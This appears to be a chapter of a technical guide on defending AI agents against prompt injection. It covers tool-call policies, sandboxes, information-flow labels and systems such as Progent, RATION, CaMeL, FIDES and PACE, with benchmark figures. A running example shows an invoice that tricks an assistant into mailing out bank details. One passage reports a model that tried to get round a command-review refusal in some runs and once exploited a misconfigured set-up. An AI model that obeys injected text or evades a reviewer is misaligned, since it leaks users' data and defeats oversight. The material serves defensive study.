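A company can restrict what its model's tool calls are able to do, even though it can't decide how often the model will obey an injected instruction. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from any error, including a model obeying an instruction in a stranger's invoice.

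Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended denying access by default and listing the exceptions. A mistake in a list of permitted actions usually blocks something legitimate, and a user complains, while a mistake in a list of forbidden actions can let something through without anyone noticing.

A policy turns these principles into something that software can apply. It is a function of the tool call that the agent proposes and the history of the run so far:

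policy(call, history) → allow, refuse or ask

"Ask" means the software holds the call until a person decides whether to allow it. The call history matters because a call that is harmless once, such as creating a calendar entry, may be harmful the fiftieth time.

### Why the check belongs outside the model

The simplest way to apply a policy is to write it into the system prompt and rely on the model to follow it. OpenAI does this with a confirmation policy that tells an agent when to get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often models caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or disclosures, in deliberately tricky workplace tasks. With the policy, the rate fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the three GPT-5.6 models scored between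 0.98 and 1.00 for asking before financial transactions, but only 0.93 or 0.94 on a general test of confirmations.

Such instructions are worth having, but the model reads them in the same context as the attacker's text and sometimes fails to follow them. A separate program between the model and its tools can compare each call's tool name and arguments with the policy without reading the invoices. An attacker who has gained full control of the model still has to get a call past that program.

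*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares such a program to a reference monitor, an idea from the 1970s. Such a monitor must check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. The first requirement is easy to violate. If the invoice assistant could also run shell commands, it could use a short script to send mail without calling the mail tool that the policy restricts.

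An agent may try to get round its limits even when there is no attacker, so those limits need to resist tampering. OpenAI tested how its models respond when Auto-review, a second model that checks commands, refuses one. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying something similar. In 0.3% of runs it exploited a badly configured set-up. GPT-6 Astra made no such attempt.

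### Tools, arguments, credentials and connections

The first choice is which tools a task gets. To enter payment dates, the invoice assistant has to search the mailbox, consult the payment rules and create calendar entries. It doesn't need to send mail, delete anything or open company files. A defence called Tool Filter asks a language model to choose the tools the task requires before the run starts. This method is crude. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested it on DTap, a benchmark covering 14 kinds of work. Tool Filter cut the share of attacked runs in which the attacker succeeded from 38.7% to 11.2%, but utility under attack fell from 65.7% to 27.3%.

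Limiting a tool's arguments is more precise than limiting which tools the assistant may use. If the user also wants the accounts department to know when the dates are in, the assistant needs the mail tool, but only to send messages without attachments to one address. A policy on arguments can set exactly that limit, whereas a list of permitted tools can only allow all mail or none.

The company can next limit the assistant's credentials, since its single sign-in carries all of the user's permissions. The agency Tenten recommends read-only access by default, with separate grants for writing, deleting and sending. The company could issue one credential that can only read mail and another that can only add calendar entries. The mail server would then reject the assistant's attempts to send a message, even if a bug in the company's own policy code let them through.

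Credentials should also expire quickly. Saltzer and Schroeder mention passwords that expire after a set date or number of uses, which limits how long a stolen password is useful. A token that lasts an hour would limit the harm if an agent passed it to another agent by mistake, but it would not stop an injected call made within that hour.

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can reach only certain files and network addresses. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, on its coding agent Claude Code, explains why a sandbox has to restrict both. A hijacked agent with open network access could send out the secret keys stored on a computer, and one with open file access could escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

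A sandbox may not cover every tool an agent uses, so its coverage is worth checking. One sandbox option for Claude Code restricts only shell commands, and Anthropic notes that the built-in file tools and MCP servers still run outside it. Anthropic also warns that any permitted outbound connection can leak whatever the agent can read. For the invoice assistant, the company could allow connections only to its mail and calendar servers and stop the chat window from loading outside images. But the mail server will deliver to any address, so the company would still need a rule about recipients.

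These limits take upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, for example, describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance," because someone has to configure each new capability.

### A policy for the invoice assistant

Here is a policy for the task of entering this week's payment dates.

```
function policy(call, history):

    if call.tool is search_mail or read_payment_rules:
        return ALLOW

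    if call.tool is create_event:
        if call.calendar is not "Payments":  return REFUSE
        if call.guests is not empty:         return REFUSE
        if history.events_created >= history.invoices_found:
            return ASK
        return ALLOW

    if call.tool is change_event:
        return ASK

    return REFUSE
```

Suppose the assistant obeys the sentence in the fifth invoice. The run then goes as follows.

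1. The assistant searches the mailbox. The first rule allows the call, and the software records that the search found five invoices.
2. The assistant creates an entry for the first invoice. The calendar is the right one, there are no guests and no entries exist yet, so the policy allows the call.
3. The assistant tries to open the bank-details file. No rule mentions the file tool, so the call reaches the last line and the policy refuses it.
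4. The assistant tries to forward the file to the outside address anyway. No rule mentions the mail tool either, and the policy refuses this call too.
5. The software returns an error message saying that the task doesn't permit the call. The assistant goes on to create the other four entries.

The policy doesn't depend on how the invoice is worded, so the attacker gains nothing by being polite. The rule about guests closes the other route out, through calendar invitations.

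The policy still leaves gaps. The fifth invoice could cause the assistant to enter a wrong date for another supplier, and that call would look exactly like a correct one. It could also cause the assistant to tell the user, in the chat window, that a supplier's bank details have changed. The policy applies only to tool calls, so it would not block that reply.

Another problem is that this policy will block the assistant if the user later asks it to forward a file, so a person or a program will have to write a new policy.

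### Progent, which writes a policy for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the policy. The model reads the user's request and the list of tools, but nothing from outsiders, and writes rules that allow or forbid tool calls based on their arguments. Ordinary software applies the rules, checking those that forbid calls first and blocking any call that no rule allows.

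In an example from the Progent paper, the user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The agent then finds that the list requires it to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so it needs more tools. Progent therefore lets a model propose a new policy after a tool returns a result.

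If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows, Progent accepts a new policy P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P′ allows nothing that P refused. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, looks for a call that would break this condition. Adding the Slack tool breaks it, so the change needs approval. Restricting Slack messages to the user's own account only narrows the policy, so it takes effect at once. When one of the recent emails asks the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the agent has no permission to send mail, and it can't get that permission without approval.

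With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo, counted by scenario, from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility stayed about the same on both. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, and hand-written rules stopped these attacks.

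To simulate a careless user, Shi and colleagues had Progent approve every expansion automatically, so the guarantee against unapproved expansion did not contribute to the 1.0% rate. The agent's protection came from a good initial policy and an updating model that attackers seldom fooled. Without updates, the initial policy reduced the rate to 2.5%. Human review of the initial policy and every expansion reduced it to zero, but Shi and colleagues assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would always reject a malicious recipient. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have little to check.

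### An independent test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on part of AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which ran the agent and wrote the policies. They used eight user tasks from each of three sets of simulated accounts and repeated the test three times. Their adaptive attack targeted the model that updates the policy. The table shows average success rates by scenario.

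| Simulated accounts | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office (mail, calendar, files) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the attack, unlike most of the detectors and trained models that Nasr and colleagues attacked. But the drop from 4.2% to 2.6% probably occurred because the attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that wording meant to reassure the policy model also made the instruction less forceful to the agent. They tried one hand-written attack, but not an automatically optimised one or one that used only calls the policy already allowed.

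The office row is the most relevant to the invoice assistant, but it doesn't show whether Progent helps, because the small model didn't follow those injections even with no defence.

With the protection, average utility under attack also fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to the language model. Shi and colleagues saw no such loss of utility with GPT-4o, so a weak policy writer may partly explain the difference. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same approach, but they did not help develop Progent.

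Results on other benchmarks are more mixed. When Du and colleagues ran Progent with GPT-5.4 on DTap, where an automated attacker generates the attacks, their success rate fell only from 38.7% to 31.1%.

### RATION, which counts as well as checks

A run can do harm even if the policy allows every call in it. Du and colleagues, at Perplexity and Purdue University, give the example of an injected log entry that makes an agent restart a service over and over. The agent has permission to restart the service, but the constant restarts make it unusable. Their system, RATION (October 2026), keeps running totals for this reason.

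Before the agent runs, a language model extracts explicit limits from the user's request, such as the permitted recipients, the maximum amount per transfer or the maximum number of emails. It also matches the request to a category of similar past tasks. The category supplies a list of tools and thresholds for the total number of calls, the number of calls that change data or contact a third party, and the number of tokens used. By default, each threshold is the 95th percentile of past harmless runs.

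RATION's software blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit or uses an unlisted tool. If a call would exceed a threshold, the software holds it, tells the agent to reconsider, and raises that threshold by half. A threshold of 10 calls becomes 15 and then 22.5, so an agent that keeps trying can continue. Du and colleagues call this quantitative risk control, but RATION measures risk by these counts and doesn't estimate how likely or severe any harm would be.

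On DTap, RATION reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%. On the other three benchmarks, the rate with RATION was at most 1.4%. On all four, agents under attack completed more of their tasks with RATION than without it. Du and colleagues also added the controls one at a time, so their results show which controls provided the protection.

| Controls in force | AgentDyn (open-ended tasks) | DTap (telecom tasks) |
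|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 42.3% |
| Explicit limits on single calls | 22.4% | 17.2% |
| Plus explicit totals | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| Plus the category's tool list | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Plus the thresholds | 1.4% | 6.4% |

Most of the protection came from ordinary rules. The thresholds, RATION's most distinctive feature, made no difference to attacks on the telecom tasks. On AgentDyn they stopped most of the remaining attacks but lowered utility under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. The theft of the bank details would probably not trigger the thresholds, because it adds only two calls to a run of about six. The tool list for calendar tasks would stop the theft, as long as past calendar tasks hadn't involved sending mail.

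When attackers optimised their text against RATION, the success rate on the telecom tasks rose from 6.4% to 12.0% with one method and 15.7% with another. Most of the successful attacks used altered tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trusted. Restoring the original descriptions before each run cut both rates to 1.2%, and it is an easy precaution for any agent that gets its tools from outside suppliers.

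RATION's main practical difficulty is that it needs a record of earlier runs. Du and colleagues built theirs by running other requests from the same benchmark without defenses. A company with a new agent has no such record and would have to start with invented requests or loose thresholds.

### Fixed or changing policies

Someone writes the invoice policy before the run, and it stays fixed from then on. Xiang and colleagues argue that many tasks are too open-ended for a fixed policy. In one of their examples, a developer asks an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing and to fix it. The agent discovers that the evidence is in a production log, and it can learn which files need changing only by reading that log. Nobody could have listed those files in advance, and allowing access to every file would defeat the purpose of having a policy.

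A fixed rule can also be both too strict and too loose. For example, a rule that lets an agent pay only recipients the user has named blocks a legitimate request to pay a bill if the recipient's details are in the invoice. The same rule doesn't cover the amount, so if the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers and the agent looks up the price online, a false price on a web page could inflate the payment. Rules based on where each value came from can deal with the false price, but they require more bookkeeping.

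When an agent's policy can change, whatever can trigger a change becomes a target. Saltzer and Schroeder described an older form of this problem. To find out whether a user can read a file, an administrator must also check whether that user can change the file's permissions, and then whether the user can change who may change them. In Progent, an email can prompt a policy change, so anyone who can send an email has some influence over the agent's permissions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may cause Progent to loosen its rules, a criticism Xiang and colleagues also make. Progent's check on expanded permissions answers this criticism well only if somebody is prepared to refuse them.

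Xiang and colleagues would still let a model judge proposed changes, but it would see a structured entry, such as a request to add one mail recipient, instead of the raw text. This gives the attacker far less room to persuade the model, although the attacker may still have chosen the recipient.

AgentDojo can't settle the dispute because, according to Xiang and colleagues, only 6 of its 97 tasks require a change of plan or policy. A fixed policy therefore looks better there than it would in work that requires such changes more often.

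A sensible compromise is to set fixed limits and let each task's policy vary within them. Progent supports this through standing rules that a company writes by hand and no task policy can override. The invoice company might forbid the assistant from ever emailing the bank-details file or inviting outsiders to calendar events. The policy for each task would then be based only on the user's request and set before the assistant opens any mail. For calendar work, there is rarely a good reason to widen that policy later. A coding agent needs more freedom, so its security has to depend more on its sandbox.

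### When to ask a person

It makes sense for an agent to ask the user before taking actions that are sometimes legitimate, hard to undo and fairly rare. For the invoice assistant, these include emailing anyone outside the company, deleting messages and changing an existing payment date. It doesn't need to ask before reading mail or adding an ordinary calendar entry. It is better for the assistant to refuse outright to email the bank-details file, since a user who wants to send it can do so by hand.

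Tenten suggests that an approval request show the target, the scope and the expected change. For an email, that means the text of the message, the name of every attachment and the recipient's full address instead of a display name. The software should build this display from the tool call itself, because the text that hijacked the agent can also shape any explanation the agent writes. The reply to the request also has to come through a channel that the attacker can't control, a condition that Claude's Dispatch feature failed to meet.

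Published figures suggest that human approval often fails to stop dangerous commands. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a test with dangerous commands, reported by the developer site Hyrax, people stopped only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automated classifier stopped 89%. People caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

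Anthropic has an interest in these numbers, since it used the data to justify making automatic review the default. Test participants also have less to lose than the owner of a real mailbox. Still, anyone who has clicked through a long series of warnings would expect the decline over a session. If a policy requires approval too often, its effect ends up close to allowing the actions without asking.

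One remedy is to ask less often. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, because actions inside the sandbox's limits no longer needed approval. Another is to ask about the whole job at once. Hyrax says that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown and infers that people read plans carefully. Some of those rejections must concern quality rather than safety, but users reject individual prompts far less often. The invoice assistant could list all five suppliers and dates on one screen before it creates any entries, so the user has a chance to spot a wrong date, which the policy cannot detect.

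### Requests that no rule can settle

Some requests don't contain enough information for even a perfect model to know what to do. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of all urgent emails, where "urgent" might mean a deadline within a day or a particular label. The problem is more dangerous for a coding agent when a stranger's instructions for fixing a bug include installing a package that may be malicious. A company can settle such cases in advance, for example with a rule that no agent runs outside code without approval.

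The invoice assistant would have the same problem if its user asked it to send the auditor whatever the auditor needs. The request leaves open who the auditor is and which documents to send, and a stranger could email plausible answers to both.

Xiang and colleagues suggest putting such questions to the user at the start, partly to avoid interruptions later. This also improves security, because before the assistant has opened any mail, nobody outside the company has had a chance to influence the question or suggest an answer. If the user gives the auditor's address then, the software can write it into the policy, and the policy will block any other address that turns up in an email.

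## Tracking where data came from before it is used

A user can give an assistant the auditor's address in advance, but the assistant has to get the payment dates from invoices that strangers wrote, so nobody can write those dates into a policy beforehand. A policy can still control what happens to such values if it considers their provenance, the record of which sources they came from. In information-flow control, software labels each piece of data by source and secrecy, updates the labels as the agent works, and checks them before each tool call.

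Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics of this method in 1976, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. At Microsoft, Costa, Köpf and colleagues adapted it to AI agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

### Labels and how they combine

A label has two parts. The integrity part is either "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an outsider could have influenced the data. The secrecy part lists the people who may read the data, although simpler systems use only "public" and "secret".

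When the agent derives a value z from two others, x and y, the software combines their labels:

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. One untrusted input therefore makes the result untrusted, and only people who may read both inputs may read the result. If Ann and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla another, only Ben may read a summary of the two. A lattice is an ordering of labels in which every pair has a join and a meet, the opposite operation, which agents don't use.

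Language models make data harder to track because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a given answer. Costa and colleagues therefore cautiously label the model's output with the join of the labels on everything in its context.

The invoice example might have these labels, assuming that the user belongs to the finance team.

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
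| The user's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The fifth invoice, including the outside address | Untrusted | The user and the invoice's sender |
| The bank-details file | Trusted | The finance team |
| Anything the model writes after reading all three | Untrusted | The user |

### The check before a call

For a call to a tool f with arguments a₁ to aₙ, the policy sets the strictest label it will accept for the decision to make the call and for each argument. The call runs only if

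label(decision) ⊑ limit(f), and label(aᵢ) ⊑ limit(aᵢ) for every i

where ⊑ means "is no stricter than". The label on the decision is that of the context in which the model made it.

Costa and colleagues build their policies from two rules. Under the first, an action with consequences may go ahead only if the model chose it in a trusted context. The second applies to tools that send data, and requires every recipient to be one of the data's authorised readers:

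recipients ⊆ readers(data)

An email has to satisfy only one of the two conditions, because requiring the second would prevent a user from ever deliberately sending a secret to someone new.

Suppose the assistant obeys the sentence in the fifth invoice.

1. The context starts with only the user's request, so it is trusted.
2. The mailbox search adds the five invoices, and the context becomes untrusted.
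3. The assistant opens the bank-details file. The policy allows this because it only reads data, and the file keeps its list of readers.
4. The assistant calls the mail tool, with the outside address as the recipient and the file as the attachment. The first rule fails because the context is untrusted. The second fails because the recipient isn't on the finance team. The software refuses the call.

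This policy is less restrictive than banning the mail tool. The assistant could still send the file to a colleague in finance. It could also send the file to the auditor if the user had asked for that and supplied the address before the assistant opened any mail.

But the first rule blocks legitimate work just as strictly. If the company applied it to calendar changes, the software would refuse all five payment dates, because the context has been untrusted since step 2.

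### CaMeL

One solution is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. In 2023 Willison proposed doing this with two models, only one of which can use tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, develops that idea. Willison explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). For the invoice task, it would work as follows.

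1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no mail, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It tags every value with its sources and permitted readers.
3. When the program needs something from an invoice, the interpreter passes the invoice to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value of the requested type, such as a date. The value inherits the invoice's tags.
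4. Before each tool call, the interpreter gives the call, its arguments and their tags to a policy function. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the function returns either "allow" or "deny".

The program might look like this:

```
invoices = search_mail("invoices received this week")
for invoice in invoices:
    supplier = extract("supplier's name", invoice, type=text)
    due_date = extract("payment due date", invoice, type=date)
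    create_event(calendar="Payments", title=supplier, date=due_date)
```

The sentence in the fifth invoice reaches only the quarantined model. Even if that model follows it, the program has no line that opens the bank-details file or sends mail.

The tags matter when a program needs to send mail. In an example from the CaMeL paper, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, using the address in the meeting notes. Someone who can alter the notes can substitute another address, so the program runs as planned but sends the document to the attacker. Willison's original pattern had this flaw. In CaMeL, the address carries a tag showing that it came from the notes, so a policy can refuse the call or ask the user. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reproduces such a planner in a formal language and confirms that an address extracted from an untrusted email stays untrusted.

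CaMeL's tags are called "capabilities", but unlike the capabilities Hardy proposed for the compiler, which give their holder the right to use a file, they only describe a value. A policy then determines whether the value may be used.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues' own system, FIDES, also hides untrusted text from the planning model, but that model chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program first. After each tool call, FIDES compares the label on each part of the result with the label on the context. If a part has a stricter label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.

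The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model extract something from it. It can also read the contents itself, which CaMeL's planning model cannot do. Once the model reads them, its context takes on the variable's label, which restricts what the agent may do afterwards.

FIDES can also record how much information a value could carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, whereas free text could contain a set of instructions. A policy might therefore let the planning model read an untrusted yes or no and still take consequential actions. In one example, the user wants to book a hotel if its rating is above 4. The quarantined model reads the reviews and answers yes or no, and the planning model decides whether to book. A false review could still cause a bad booking, but it could not make the agent take a new kind of action.

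### Results and costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows how many injections succeeded in total and, for each set of simulated accounts, the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
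| Ordinary agent, label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding text stopped most attacks, but stopping all of them required the checks. Hiding text also helped the agent complete more tasks under those checks, more than doubling utility on Slack compared with an ordinary agent under the same kind of check. FIDES still completed far fewer banking and Slack tasks than the undefended agent. Using o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's utility to between 54% and 68%, compared with 70% to 96% for an undefended agent using o1.

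The zeros come from a manual review. AgentDojo's functions counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but Costa and colleagues discounted them. Across all their tests, they discounted cases in which the software had blocked the call, the policy permitted the action, or the attack changed only the text of an answer. Discounting blocked calls is clearly right. The other two corrections remove attacks that the policies never tried to stop but that might matter to someone using the agent.

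*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as eliminating nearly all injections on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, put its completion rate at 67%. That is a substantial loss if the undefended agent completes far more tasks. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss from such defences at up to 30%.

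CaMeL also takes longer. Tallam and Miller say it roughly doubles the number of model calls, and they estimate that reading ten emails could take more than ten seconds. *ToolFence* (2026), which tested CaMeL against other defences, found it much slower than prompts or filters. FIDES needs extra turns whenever it consults the quarantined model, although Costa and colleagues had not tried to make it efficient. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies, a burden the CaMeL paper acknowledges.

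Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of FIDES's designers, argue that secure agents are usually compared unfairly with undefended ones. The secure agent has to work without human help, while the undefended agent acts freely where a real product would ask for approval. They therefore made the undefended agent request approval for every consequential action. With o3-mini, the undefended agent needed about 48 approvals over the AgentDojo tasks it completed, compared with 19 for FIDES. Without any approvals, the undefended agent completed 24% of the tasks and FIDES completed 50%.

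This is a good argument for a company that would otherwise supervise its agent closely. The comparison matters less to a company that would let the agent run unsupervised anyway, since that company would notice only the lost tasks.

### What the guarantees cover

CaMeL guarantees what *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity. Only the planning model, which never reads untrusted text, determines which calls may run, in what order and under what conditions. The values in those calls can still be wrong, and protecting them depends on the tags and policies.

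For FIDES, the guarantee about trusted actions follows from the check itself: the software refuses any call whose label breaks the policy. Costa and colleagues also show that the system can enforce a secrecy property known as explicit secrecy. Take any fixed sequence of tool calls, and let g be its combined effect on the stored data. If d₁ and d₂ are two versions of that data that differ only in their secrets, then

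g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

where =ₗ means that the results look the same to someone who can read only public data.

The words "fixed sequence" matter because a secret can affect which calls the agent makes. If the assistant sends a supplier a routine message only when the company's balance is high, the supplier learns something about the balance, even if the message contains no figures. A stronger property, non-interference, would also rule out this leak, but Costa and colleagues consider it impractical because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible change after the agent had read a secret. Timing can also leak information, and Tallam and Miller point out that a loop in a CaMeL program could reveal a secret number through how many requests it makes.

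Both designs assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, that the labels and policies are correct, and that every tool call passes through the check. A poisoned tool description violates these assumptions because the planning model reads it as trusted text. A user who unknowingly pastes an attacker's instructions into a request also violates them. The guarantees also don't cover cases where the planning model misunderstands an honest request.

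### When labels spread too far

Labels can only become stricter when data is combined, so by the end of a long task an agent can be allowed to do almost nothing. Hiding text in variables delays this but doesn't prevent it. The designers' other remedies all relax a label, and each adds something that has to be trustworthy.

Prudentia, an agent by Kolluri and colleagues, lets the user endorse untrusted data, which changes its label to trusted. For example, if a to-do list in an email has ten items, endorsing the email once replaces ten separate approvals. Prudentia also gives the planning model the labels and policies so that the model can avoid violations. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59% of the AgentDojo tasks without human help, nine percentage points more than FIDES.

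Endorsement is risky for something like an invoice. If the user endorsed the fifth invoice without noticing the polite sentence, the assistant would read it in a trusted context. The first rule would then let the assistant send the bank details without further approval. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people stop malicious actions, which is optimistic given how rarely people stopped dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. Endorsing only the extracted date would be safer.

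Strict labels would stop an agent that has read a secret from sending outsiders even a thank-you note. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system for deciding when such an agent may write to outsiders. FlowSeal keeps a register of sensitive records, their owners and the people who may receive them. Software outside the agent's model intercepts every attempt to write or share something, allows messages to approved recipients and blocks those to forbidden ones. If a recipient is neither approved nor forbidden, a separate language model compares the message with the protected records the agent has read and answers only "safe" or "blocked".

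Shim and colleagues studied people who extract private information through ordinary requests, without injecting instructions. Their new attacks obtained between 44% and 76% of the sensitive items against a defence that relied on the agent's own judgement. With FlowSeal, leakage was between 0% and 3.3% in all their tests, and utility was 72.4%, close to the 75.9% of the best alternative. In a smaller test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage under one attack was 34.7% with an earlier defence and zero with FlowSeal.

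Under FlowSeal's theorem, protected information can reach an unauthorised recipient only if the checking model wrongly answers "safe". The software guarantees that a check takes place, but not that the answer is right. Shim and colleagues also exclude prompt injection from their threat model, so we can infer little from these numbers about the fifth invoice. They did not test FIDES, and they say a language model enforces its policies, although Costa and colleagues' design performs the checks in ordinary code.

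### Tasks whose plan depends on what the agent reads

In some tasks, such as "Do whatever the auditor's email asks", untrusted text determines what the agent does next rather than just supplying a value. Costa and colleagues put 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks in this category, but about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks. FIDES can handle some of these tasks by reducing the untrusted text to a choice from a short list. It is designed to block many of the others, such as making a payment by following instructions in a file.

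CaMeL is stricter because its program stays fixed once the run begins. The program can include branches for situations the planning model predicts, but Xiang and colleagues object that even an ordinary error, such as a missing software component, can break a plan the agent can't revise.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of CaMeL on AgentDyn, the benchmark of open-ended tasks that Du and colleagues used to test RATION. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with two of the three models and under 4% with the third, while undefended agents completed 63% to 75%. CaMeL might do better if it were adapted more carefully to the benchmark, but it would have to improve a great deal to be useful for open-ended tasks.

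Foerster and colleagues tried to make fixed plans work for agents that operate a screen, where the planning model has to anticipate pop-ups, login pages and failed clicks. Their plans averaged about 40 branches, versus about four for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, which is more than one might expect from a plan written without looking at the screen, but few companies would accept that loss.

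### PACE

PACE (Li et al., October 2026) lets the agent plan freely and read untrusted text. PACE uses two checks to make its decision just before each tool call, when the exact arguments are known.

The path check uses a graph of where data has travelled during the run. If a route leads from untrusted or protected data to an unsafe effect, PACE looks for the least disruptive way to cut it, which usually means blocking the call. The authority check lists the call's effects, such as sending a specific file to a specific person, and compares them with permissions derived only from the user's authenticated request. These permissions can limit the purpose, arguments, budget and time allowed.

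Li and colleagues compared PACE with CaMeL on AgentDojo. Each cell shows the attack success rate for the most successful group of attacks, followed by utility.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0%; 62.6% | 0.3%; 35.1% | 0.0%; 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8%; 75.7% | 28.1%; 60.0% | 5.1%; 75.3% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 100.0%; 73.8% | 36.1%; 57.0% | 8.1%; 72.1% |

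Across eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. It reduced utility by at most three percentage points. On a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, which CaMeL and FIDES don't cover, attacks succeeded at most 2.7% of the time against PACE, compared with 33% to 87% against undefended agents.

The results for rival defences need some caution. A 36% success rate against CaMeL is hard to reconcile with earlier reports that it stops nearly everything, though attacks that change only an answer's text might account for some of it. On WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, Li and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often against agents with FIDES than against agents with no defence. Kolluri and colleagues expected FIDES to perform about as well on WASP as Prudentia, which stopped every attack. FIDES only hides text and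 refuses calls, so it shouldn't make an agent easier to hijack. The labels or policies in Li and colleagues' newer test were probably wrong.

PACE's proofs also don't apply to the version that Li and colleagues tested. In the version the proofs cover, a call that fails the path check can't run unchanged. The tested version can restore such a call if the authority check approves it, which keeps the agent useful but loses the guarantee that no path remains. A separate experiment on 1,167 cases with the Qwen model shows why Li and colleagues made this compromise.

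| Checks in force | AgentDojo attacks succeeding | AgentDojo utility | AgentDyn attacks succeeding | AgentDyn utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Path check only | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Authority check only | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Complete system | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

The path check alone stopped the attacks by blocking nearly all the work. The authority check, which resembles a detailed set of permissions for each task, was almost as secure, with a much smaller loss of utility. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the full combination showed no unique security benefit. Even the complete system halved utility on this sample of AgentDyn, so the three-point limit doesn't hold for every mix of tasks.

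An automated attacker that adapted to PACE failed in all 30 cases, whereas attacks succeeded in 21 of the 30 without the defence. With so few cases, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11%. The attacker also attempted only actions outside the user's request, which the authority check is designed to catch.

### Wrong labels

All these systems depend on correct labels, and benchmarks make labelling look easier than it is. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but it relied on knowing where every attack would arrive, which a company has to guess.

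Secrecy labels involve guesswork too. Costa and colleagues inferred an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, so a label may be too strict if people have shared the email more widely. A label that is too loose is more dangerous. If someone copies the bank details into a document that the whole company and its contractors can read, the copy takes the document's label, and the assistant may send the details to any of those readers.

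Software can assign the wrong integrity labels if it trusts everything in the company's files, which may include saved attachments from suppliers. Tallam and Miller propose permanently tagging values taken from uploaded files so that a policy can keep those values out of irreversible actions. The assistant's notes also need lasting labels.

Costa and colleagues mention that a system might upgrade a document to trusted after a prompt injection classifier approves it, but they warn that this could weaken the guarantees. This would be a poor choice for the invoice assistant, because the classifier would probably approve the polite sentence.

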